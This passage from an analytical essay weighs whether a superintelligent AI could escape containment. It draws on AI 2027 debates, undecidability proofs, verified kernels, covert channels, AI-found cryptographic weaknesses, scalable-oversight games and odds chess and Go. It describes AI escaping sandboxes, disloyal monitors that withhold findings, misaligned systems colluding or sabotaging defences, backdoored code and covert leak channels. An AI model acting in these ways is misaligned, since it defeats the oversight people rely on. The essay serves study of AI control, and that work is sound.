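A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* dismissed the Swedish scores, saying that one "can't get any juice out of this data". The commenter argued that high pay and the transfer of skills between companies suggested that executives' ability matters a good deal. Another commenter cited a study of the same Swedish data that linked cognitive ability to executives' pay and the size of their companies, though the effect was not very large.

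Another commenter objected to the comparison with chaos. The weather keeps returning to the same range of states, so the effects of its starting point fade, but wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling into such a range. This objection seems right, and it weakens the argument considerably, because a planner can accumulate resources that will be useful in most distant futures without predicting which one will happen.

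A more basic problem is that Barak and Edelman's argument offers little protection against an escape. Finding a fault in a sandbox is a short task with a clear test of success, and they expect AI to surpass current human performance at hacking. The argument offers more protection after an escape, when a system would have to plan for years among unpredictable people to gain lasting control. Before an escape, they rely mainly on prevention, and they hope that people will use AI tools to formally verify a much wider range of software.

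### When the defenders have AI too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, develops this last idea in a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's worse ending, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

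Small defences can add up. Buterin suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. These are rough guesses about technology that barely exists, but they show why the outcome depends on the attacker's ability relative to that of defenders using their own AI.

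Buterin sets three preconditions. Consensus-1 must not control all the local authorities in charge of physical security. It must not be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking. And it must not have so much control over public information that nobody wants to prepare.

He admits that he is more optimistic about hacking than most specialists. An attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug-finder would find many faults, but developers with similar tools can find and fix them before releasing the software. His evidence that the bug rate is falling is weak because it comes from an AI-generated survey. He also argues that either a hundred million superintelligent copies could write secure code for critical systems, or superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario assumes. The obvious reply is that the copies could write such code but might not do so for us.

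The defenders' AI can be somewhat weaker than the AI it guards, because its task may be easier. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 hours of thinking at human speed to find a way out, plus one hour of waiting for events outside. If it thinks a thousand times faster than a person, it escapes after two hours. Suppose also that a monitor needs only 100 hours of thinking to recognise the attempt, and runs 500 times faster than a person. It raises the alert after 12 minutes, and engineers who take another 20 minutes to cut the connection finish 88 minutes before the agent would have escaped. With these invented figures, containment would still hold if the monitor ran at a sixteenth of the agent's speed.

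Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect such an advantage. In theoretical computer science, checking a solution is generally easier than finding one, and undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics that took humanity thousands of years to discover. But an author who wants to be understood tries to make the work easy to check, and an escaping system would try to hide what it was doing. If the monitor lacks a concept it needs to recognise the attempt, running it faster won't help.

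A small gap in capability can also become a large one. Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if all AI systems grow exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if the growth rate itself rises, the leader pulls further ahead. If capability doubles every six months, a defender six months behind has half the leader's capability. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same delay leaves the defender with one sixty-fourth.

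In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, but feared that a six-month lead would be too large during such rapid progress. Tom Davidson thought six months would be fine, because both a takeover and the defences against it would have to wait years for physical construction. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would build the defences in time, and asked why no AI was already available to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis.

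The more serious problem is that the defenders' AI may be untrustworthy. Even a very capable monitor is useless if it doesn't report what it finds. Kokotajlo points out that in the scenario's worse ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal assistants to hand out. Abram Demski adds that all the new defensive technology would come from AI, and that the best systems would belong to one coalition. Those systems could fail to produce the most important defence, or produce a poor version of it.

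Davidson replied that people might notice such sabotage, because human experts could draw up their own list of promising defences and compare it with the AI's. Kokotajlo doubted that people would ever agree on whether an omission was sabotage or just a difference of opinion.

Using several monitors helps only if they fail independently. If each of three monitors independently has a 10% chance of being disloyal, all three will be disloyal one time in a thousand, but a shared flaw in their training could raise that to one time in ten. Demski expects even rival companies to train their systems on similar data with similar methods. Lukas Finnveden fears that several misaligned systems would cooperate against people and divide the gains, while Davidson thinks one of them might prefer to inform on the rest for a reward. Finnveden thinks such deals are worth trying but unreliable, partly because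 people may eventually be unable to judge which accusations are true.

The two conditions are also hard to meet together. Developers have most reason to trust a small, well-studied model, but that model is also the most likely to miss something. Aided defence therefore works only while some AI system is both trustworthy enough to rely on and capable enough to understand the attacker. Buterin accepts part of this, saying that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

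### Which arguments deny claim A

Someone can reject the fear behind claim A without rejecting the claim, by arguing that the gap between AI and people will stay small. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this way when they say that AI cannot get ahead of people who use AI, and so does Buterin when he argues for spreading advanced AI widely. Both arguments count against premise 1, that AI could get so far ahead of people.

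Chapman and Grace support only the modest version of claim C, that other factors can outweigh intelligence when the gap in intelligence is not too large. Barak and Edelman's argument from unpredictability supports a stronger version, since unpredictability would limit any planner, however intelligent. But their argument concerns long-term strategy, and a system might not need long-term strategy to escape.

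Two of the arguments do contradict claim A. One is Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to withhold power from AI systems however capable they become. They assert this more than they defend it, because they say they do not know what will come after the moderately advanced world their essay describes. The other is Buterin's claim that critical code can become free of the flaws an attacker needs, a hope that Barak and Edelman share. Being better at finding flaws is no advantage against a barrier that has none, so escape would still take a long time however large the gap in intelligence.

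This second argument also avoids much of the problem of trust. A simple program can check a formal proof that code meets its specification, so the defenders don't need to trust the AI that wrote the code or the proof. They must still trust the checker and the hardware, and be sure that the specification rules out everything they want to prevent.

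## What mathematics guarantees against any adversary

Some defenders of claim A cite a proof that containment is impossible, while some critics hope for code that is proven to have no flaws. A proof can cover every possible opponent, including superintelligent ones that nobody can test. But it holds only under its assumptions, which a real sandbox may not meet.

### The undecidability proof

The best-known impossibility result comes from *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper by the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues that circulated in 2016 and appeared in a journal in 2021. It builds on the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm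 on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and allows it to act otherwise. Their proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is an algorithm, Harm, that always finishes and correctly reports whether a given program will harm humans when it runs on a given input.
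2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, does something that certainly harms humans.
3. Running *T* harms nobody, because it is pure calculation. So HaltHarm causes harm if *T* stops, and only then.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether *T* stops.
5. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

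To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent program can simulate any other program and can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that nobody can compute the strategy that containment requires.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on intelligence. HaltHarm is an unintelligent program, and the ability to simulate any other program doesn't indicate intelligence, since every common programming language has it. If the theorem ruled out containing a superintelligence, it would also rule out containing payroll software. Alfonseca and colleagues partly concede this, observing that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, and are right to feel safe. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence because it would adapt in unpredictable ways, but that argument is separate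 from the theorem.

The theorem also concerns only a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every possible program. It does not rule out proofs that particular programs are safe, or a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Engineers could run only the programs such a checker approves. This would block some harmless programs, so it would fail the paper's definition of containment, which requires letting harmless programs act. It would still contain every harmful program in the ordinary sense. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that verification works only for highly restricted programs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. That may be true, but it is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the theorem.

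Finally, a barrier doesn't need to predict anything. An engineer who stops every program after an hour doesn't need to know which ones would have run forever, and removing a computer's network cable blocks harmless messages as well as harmful ones. The proof itself relies on a perfect barrier. In step 3, *T* can be any program, even a superintelligent one, and running it is safe because a Turing machine, the idealised computer of the theory, is "isolated from the external world". The paper's objection to isolating a real system is that people would lose the benefits of having it.

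The theorem therefore shows that no monitor can read the code of an arbitrary program and predict all the harm it will do without ever raising a false alarm. This limit on monitoring gives little support to premise 3, that every useful channel leaves some way out.

### A message that no mind can read

Some guarantees hold against an opponent of any intelligence. The clearest example comes from the *one-time pad*, a cipher that the mathematician Claude Shannon analysed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949).

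Suppose an engineer wants to send a colleague the message WAIT over a network on which an AI system can read everything. The two met beforehand and agreed on four random letters, QKBX, as a key. The engineer numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and subtracts 26 from any total above 25. W is 22 and Q is 16, which makes 38, or 12 after the subtraction, so the first letter sent is M. The other three letters are K, J and Q. The colleague receives MKJQ and subtracts the key to recover WAIT.

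The AI system can try all 26^4 = 456,976 possible keys, but that doesn't help, because each key produces a different message:

| Key tried on MKJQ | Resulting message |
|---|---|
| QKBX | WAIT |
| HZFM | FLEE |
| UGWN | SEND |

Every four-letter string appears exactly once in the full list, and all the keys were equally likely. By Bayes' rule,

P(message | MKJQ) = P(message) × P(MKJQ | message) / P(MKJQ).

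The chance of seeing MKJQ is 1 in 456,976 whatever the message was, so the last two terms cancel. If the system gave WAIT a 30% chance before it saw the letters, it should still give WAIT a 30% chance afterwards. A more intelligent system might start with a better guess because it knows the engineers' habits, but it learns nothing more from the ciphertext.

The guarantee holds only if the key is random, secret and at least as long as the message, and the engineers never reuse it. If they encrypt two messages with the same key, anyone can subtract one ciphertext from the other to cancel the key, which leaves a relation between the two messages that a good codebreaker can exploit. The pad also doesn't hide that the engineers are communicating, or stop the system from blocking or altering the message.

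### What a verified kernel guarantees

A sandbox needs a guarantee about what a program can do, which is harder to provide than secrecy. The best-known system with such a guarantee is seL4, a *kernel*, which is the core part of an operating system and controls every program's use of memory and hardware. In 2009 a team led by the computer scientist Gerwin Klein proved that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The proof is machine-checked, meaning that a computer verified every step. Later proofs showed that a program in one compartment cannot alter the data in another unless the kernel's configuration allows it.

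The proof covers every sequence of requests that a program could make to the kernel, so it holds however cleverly the program chooses them. The halting problem is no obstacle, because Klein's team proved a property of one kernel, which they had designed with verification in mind, and did not have to predict what any program running on it would do.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, several hundred lines of assembly code and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but no proof about software can remove the assumption about hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in widely used processors that could let a program learn data the processor should have kept from it. The kernel could leak data on such a processor even if its code matched its specification.

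The specification may also permit something that the engineers would not want. In the invented sandbox, a verified kernel could ensure that the agent connects only to the download server. The server's own safety would depend on other software, which probably nobody has verified. Klein's team spent about twenty person-years on a kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines, while an ordinary operating system has tens of millions. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, so verification may come to take much less work.

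### The confinement problem

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described a related difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a program that someone else wrote, and wants to be sure that the program passes none of it to anyone else. Blocking the program from writing files or sending messages is not enough, because if it sends its owner a bill for the work, the amount could encode some of the data. Lampson also identified *covert channels*, which nobody intended to carry information. For example, a program could encode data by changing how busy the computer is, which other programs may be able to detect.

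Finding every covert channel in a real computer is very difficult, which favours claim A, but defenders can limit how much a channel carries. A receiver who gets *n* bits can distinguish at most 2^*n* messages, however intelligent the sender is. If a sandbox leaks one bit per second, an AI model with a one-terabyte file would need about 250,000 years to copy itself out, unless the receiver already had most of the file. It could leak a 128-bit key in just over two minutes. The leak is therefore negligible as a way for the model to copy itself, but serious if engineers are worried about a stolen key.

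Bits also measure information rather than influence. If engineers ask an AI whether some software is safe to install, the answer is a single bit, but a wrong answer could lead them to install software that opens the sandbox. Limiting the channel would not have helped the masters in Vinge's story.

### Guarantees that rest on unproved hardness

The one-time pad is impractical for most purposes because people must exchange a key as long as all the messages they will ever send. The internet relies instead on *public-key cryptography*, which lets strangers communicate securely and lets a computer check who signed a piece of software. A download server that accepts only signed packages depends on it. Public-key cryptography has weaker guarantees than the one-time pad. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that researchers can often prove that an efficient attack on a scheme would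 yield an efficient way to solve some mathematical problem. How hard that problem is remains an open question.

Nobody has proved that any public-key scheme is secure. Such a proof would also establish that P does not equal NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The evidence that these problems are hard is mostly that people have tried to solve them efficiently and failed.

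Computational Complexity's blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) illustrates how weak this evidence is. It reproduces a draft from two years earlier that discusses 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The known methods took time proportional to roughly the square of the list's length, and the author believed that no method could have a smaller exponent. Many people had looked for one without success, which the author wrote "is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". The author posted the draft in November 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had announced new results, and called it dated.

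If everyone who has tried to solve a problem has failed, that is a good reason to expect the next human to fail, but a much weaker reason to expect failure from a system far more capable than any of them. Claim A is about that kind of system.

### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis result changed

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2^*n* attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero.

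In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time. Its exponent is at most a constant times

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*).

The factor multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model discovered. Both results have machine-checked proofs.

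The refutation removed support for many theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem is hard". One concerned the time needed to find a large group of points in a network that all connect to one another. The refutation also disproved a stronger version of the hypothesis. But the new algorithm's running time still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, so whether P equals NP remains open.

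The result also did not make any actual 3-SAT problem easier. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. The announcement damaged confidence in expert opinion about which problems are hard, but it would not have weakened a barrier that relied on the difficulty of 3-SAT at realistic sizes.

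### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard when, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better attack. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert in the relevant mathematics and mostly gave project management advice.

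For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. That number still grows exponentially with the size of the key, so larger versions remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the original security but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. No deployed system became less secure, because nobody was using HAWK yet.

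Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), finds it especially concerning that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. If earlier attacks lacked only thoroughness, a moderate capability gap or more hours of work may be enough to break other schemes that few people have studied.

The same project had much less success against AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The model improved the best attack of its type on a seven-round version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attacker would still need the defender to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. At a billion messages a second, that would take about a million billion years. The full cipher, which scrambles its input in at least ten rounds, was unaffected. Green thinks ciphers like AES are more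 robust because their designers could deliberately make them messy, whereas public-key schemes need a neat mathematical structure that an attacker may be able to exploit.

A failed search for an attack, whether by an AI system or a person, is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. In the AES work, the model concluded in its first runs that there was nothing easy to find. It produced the improvement only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for something new.

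### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Unlike the HAWK result, these weaknesses affect systems that people use. They are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing software bugs would not remove them. The companies said the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose to withstand quantum computers. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in those standards after assessing Anthropic's published research.

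The companies have not published their methods, and outsiders disagree about which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from US National Security Agency guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very widely used in public-key schemes, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), noted that the agency still accepts RSA, an older scheme, and took this as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers. Hurst is less sure about the elliptic curves, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified the same alternatives. This also weakens Bellovin's inference, since the agency might have repeated its old advice whether or not factoring had become easier.

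Defenders are responding by replacing the algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Replacement works if it finishes before an attacker finds the same weaknesses, and if the new algorithms are sound. Their security also depends on math problems that have not been proved hard, so an attacker far more capable than the defenders might break them too. If every public-key scheme failed, people could still exchange keys in person and use a cipher like AES or a one-time pad, though this would be much less convenient.

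### Chaos as a limit on prediction

Mathematics also limits what a contained AI can do. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that chaos makes some things unpredictable for any intelligence. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Chaos is also why Barak and Edelman expected even the best weather model to lose its advantage over long periods.

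Billiard balls show how quickly this can happen. Suppose a ball rolls towards another one ten ball-widths away, and a forecaster's estimate of its direction is wrong by a tiny angle ε, measured in radians. When the ball arrives, the forecast of its position is off to one side by 10ε ball-widths. The struck ball leaves along the line between the two centres, which are one ball-width apart at the moment of contact. A sideways error of 10ε ball-widths therefore turns that line by about 10ε radians. The struck ball sets off with ten times the original error, and if the next ball is again ten ball-widths away, the error grows tenfold again. After *n* collisions, the error is about

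ε × 10^*n*.

Once the error in the ball's predicted direction reaches 0.1 radians, or about six degrees, the forecast is off by a ball-width over the next stretch, and the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit anything.

| Starting error in radians | Collisions before the forecast fails |
|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 2 |
| 10^-6 | 5 |
| 10^-9 | 8 |
| 5 × 10^-17 | about 15 |

Making the measurement a thousand times more precise adds only three collisions. The last row is roughly the limit quantum uncertainty sets for a pool ball moving at one metre per second, so nobody could forecast much further than fifteen collisions, even with perfect instruments and unlimited intelligence.

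Chaos limits prediction more than control. A player who could nudge the balls after every collision would not need a long forecast, just as a pilot can land in gusty wind without predicting each gust. Chaos is also little help against an attack on software, because engineers design computers to give the same output for the same input. It is a greater obstacle to long plans that involve people outside the sandbox, and engineers can make those plans harder for an AI to correct by restricting what enters the sandbox as well as what leaves it.

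## Games in which the skill gap can be measured

A containment proof holds against any opponent, but few real barriers have such a proof. For barriers without one, it would help to know how quickly the weaker side's chances fall as the capability gap grows. Competitive games are good for measuring this because the same players can meet many times and every game has a clear result.

### From rating points to chances of winning

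The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess players use. The difference between two players' ratings, the *Elo gap*, predicts what share of the points the weaker one will score, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

With a gap of 400 points, the exponent is 1, so the weaker player expects 1/11 of the points, or about 9%.

| Elo gap | Weaker side's expected score |
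|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% |

The expected score never reaches zero because of how the formula is defined, not because of evidence from games. At very large gaps the weaker side almost never scores, so statisticians usually estimate such gaps using players in between. If A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 above C, then A should be 800 above C. This works only if skill behaves like a single quantity, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.

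### Oversight as a game

A chess rating is a poor predictor of how well someone would guard a sandbox. To get closer to that task, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) had language models play games in which one side, the *Houdini*, tries to defeat oversight and the other, the *Guard*, tries to prevent it. The researchers used the win rates to give each model a rating for each role in each game. They then compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The leaderboard is an imperfect measure of intelligence because voters may also reward answers for being pleasant.

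Engels and colleagues proposed that skill at a task depends on general skill *g* in three stages. Below some level *g*₁, a model can't really play, and small improvements make no difference. Between *g*₁ and a higher level *g*₂, task skill rises in a straight line. Above *g*₂ there is nothing left to gain. In symbols, task skill is

- *E*₁ when *g* is below *g*₁,
- *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂,
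- *E*₁ + *α*(*g*₂ − *g*₁) when *g* is above *g*₂.

The slope *α* is the number of rating points a model gains at the task for each point of general skill.

One test of the idea used a version of Nim, a counting game with a known solution. Two players take turns to raise a count by between 1 and 4, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 can always win from there, because the opponent can only reach 17, 18, 19 or 20. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning numbers, so the first player can always win by starting with 1. Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other. The ratings roughly followed the predicted shape, with some deviations among the weaker models, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy.

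On the upper plateau, a task has no headroom left, in Grace's sense. Suppose the Houdini's task rating levels off 200 points above the Guard's. The Guard then wins 24% of the games, however far the Houdini is past the ceiling. Claim A therefore requires that escape have no such ceiling, or one far above anything the guards can reach.

### Four games with the same general gap

Engels and colleagues then used four games that resemble oversight more closely:

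- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge, who is the Guard, picks the answer that seems right.
- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret enemy. The enemy removes a player each night, and the survivors talk and vote someone out each day. The villagers are the Guards.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini adds a hidden fault to a working program, which must still pass its usual tests. The Guard inspects the program and decides whether it contains such a fault.
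- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor. A third model narrates what happens over five simulated months and decides whether the AI got out.

The table shows how much general skill helped each side and the estimated chance that oversight succeeds against a Houdini with a general rating 400 points higher.

| Game | Effect of general skill on the Houdini | Effect on the Guard | Success at a 400-point gap |
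|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Almost none | Clear gain | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Clear gain | Larger gain | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Steep gain | Small gain | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Almost none | Clear gain | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time in Debate, so a success rate of 51.7% means that oversight barely works. A player acting at random would almost never win the other three games, so their much lower success rates are not directly comparable with Debate's.

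The same general gap produces different results because the formula for winning uses the gap *at the task*. Let *b* be the Houdini's lead over the Guard at the task when both have the same general skill, and let *m* be the slope of the Houdini's line. If the Houdini's general rating is then Δ points higher, the gap at the task is

*b* + *m*Δ.

Suppose Δ = 400. If the task favours the Guard by 200 points and general skill doesn't help the Houdini, the gap is −200 and the Guard wins 76% of the time. If the task favours neither side and the slope is 1, the gap is 400 and the Guard wins 9% of the time. With a slope of 2, the gap is 800 and the Guard wins 1%. In Wargames, general skill barely helped the Houdini, so the low success rate probably comes mostly from *b*, meaning that the game was hard for the monitor.

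Backdoor Code had the most worrying slopes, because general skill helped the attacker much more than the inspector. The stronger models were better at producing a fault that worked but no better at hiding it, since a Guard was about as likely to catch a working fault whichever model had written it. This is mildly reassuring about monitoring, although the faults were simple and often obvious to people.

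### Chains of overseers

The success rates above are for the best available chain of overseers. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a somewhat more capable one. If that succeeds, people trust the second model too and have it oversee a third, and so on up to the target. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

A chain of overseers helps only when the task favours the Guard. Suppose both slopes are 1, the target is 400 points above the first Guard in general skill, and the task gives the Guard a 400-point advantage when the two models are equally skilled. A single overseer wins half the time. With two steps of 200 points each, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. But if the task favours neither side, one overseer succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two only 6%, because each step is more likely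 to fail than succeed.

The estimates generally fall as the target gets stronger, even with the best number of steps. In Debate, they fall towards 50%. This supports the modest version of claim C more than the ambitious one. The modest version is that other factors can outweigh a capability gap up to some size.

However, the strongest model tested was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines beyond that range to cover a 400-point gap. They also assumed that skill does not level off, although it did in their own Nim test. The calculation treats the steps as independent, so a flaw shared by several models in the chain could make the true chances worse.

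### How much skill a rook is worth

Engels and colleagues measured what happens when one side is more capable than the other. Handicap chess, also called *odds* chess, shows how large an advantage in resources the weaker side needs to compensate.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program far stronger than any human. Its developers run versions that start without some of their pieces. In November 2025, 19 strong players played these versions for prize money in Jerusalem. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman describes the results in *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). In 31 games without one of its rooks, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at the speed of a fast game and played up to a dozen games at once on a home computer.

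Playing without a rook, Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which corresponds to a rating advantage of about 155 points under the Elo formula. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so it performed like a player rated 2321, roughly the level of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster.

Kaufman has estimated how strong a person must be to score 50% at each handicap. The two columns use different rating scales, so only comparisons within a column make sense.

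| Leela starts without | Slow games, international rating | Fast games, rating on the website Lichess |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | about 2600 | about 3200 |
| A rook | about 2400 | about 3050 |
| The queen | no estimate | about 2550 |

Having Leela give up a rook instead of a knight is worth about 150 to 200 rating points to the human, and having it give up the queen instead of a rook is worth another 500. The value of a knight handicap over no handicap is harder to estimate, because nobody can score enough points against Leela without a handicap to place it on the human scale. Rating lists based on games between programs put the best programs at around 3600. If that rating were equivalent to 3600 on the human scale, a knight and plenty of thinking time would together offset about 1,000 points of skill.

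Extra time to think also helps human players a great deal. In fast games without a rook, Leela scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against some of the world's top 50 players, a performance rating of 2909. This is nearly 600 points above its performance in Jerusalem. The Elo formula predicts that a player with a 600-point advantage will score about 97%. The comparison isn't exact, because the opponents were different, but it suggests that extra time helps people at least as much as some of the extra pieces do.

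The value of a piece also depends on what else is on the board. In a harder variant, Leela gives up its queen and the human gives up a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimated that this differs from ordinary queen odds by more than 400 points. In early 2026 the project offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 fast games of the harder variant. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds before anyone won the prize. Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest fast players in the world, won it by 20 points to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day.

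Records of casual online games are less reliable. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts these games by the human's rating and the pieces Leela starts without, but suggests that the results are biased in Leela's favour. One spike in the data came from a single user who had played more than a thousand games.

These results show that resources can outweigh a very large gap in skill, which supports claim C in its modest form. They also show how much of that advantage a defender can lose through mistakes. A perfect player with an extra rook would never lose, yet masters with an extra rook lost more often than they won. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with a Lichess accuracy score below 97%, and some people lost with scores above 90%. Similarly, a sandbox that would hold if its operators made no mistakes may fail because they make some.

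The handicap a top player needs is also growing. Kaufman doubts that when the project began, about two years before the Jerusalem event, anyone imagined Leela beating grandmasters by wide margins while playing without a rook. The developers achieved this partly by making the program stronger and partly by training versions of it to play from bad positions against people who make mistakes. By analogy, an AI system's general ability may be a poor predictor of how well it would do inside a sandbox, if something in its training had prepared it for that situation.

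### A two-stone head start in Go

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, a free program that is much stronger than any human. Shin had a two-stone handicap in his favor in each game. He lost the first game but won the match by taking the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5 points (Segye Ilbo, 2026).

The handicap was worth about 17 or 18 points. KataGo recovered much of that deficit in the second game and rather less in the third. Shin also had five hours for each game. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026). In the second game, Shin planned to shrink the open area of the board early so that KataGo had less room to catch up. In the third, he avoided fights and held on to territory.

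Three games are too few to estimate a rating, but they illustrate how a defender with a lead can hold off a stronger side without outplaying it. The defender only has to give up the lead slowly enough that the game ends first. Engineers can use the same method by keeping an agent's runs short and rebuilding the sandbox between them, provided that nothing the agent has gained carries over.

### The weak program that beat KataGo

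Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in early 2023, as Choi reported at the time in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*. He won by using a weakness that he and other researchers had found with a computer, not by playing better Go than KataGo. Despite these wins, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) described Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo.

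Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing themselves, but this one learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo. It could check what the copy would do in any position but had no access to the copy's weights. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

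One program won more than 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Although the program lost to human amateurs, it beat KataGo by drawing it into a position with a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly judged safe until it was too late to save them. The same trick worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts could learn it and use it without a computer's help.

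No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. The new program's 97% score against KataGo implies that it is about 600 points stronger. The amateur beats the new program, but if KataGo is 1,000 points above the amateur, the new program should be 1,600 points above the amateur and lose only about one game in 10,000. General strength at Go is therefore not enough to predict who will win a particular match, especially when one side has prepared for the other.

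### Attempts to repair the flaw

KataGo's developer began adding examples of the ring position to its training in December 2022. The improved versions defended well against the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested whether this repair and two others would withstand attackers that could adapt.

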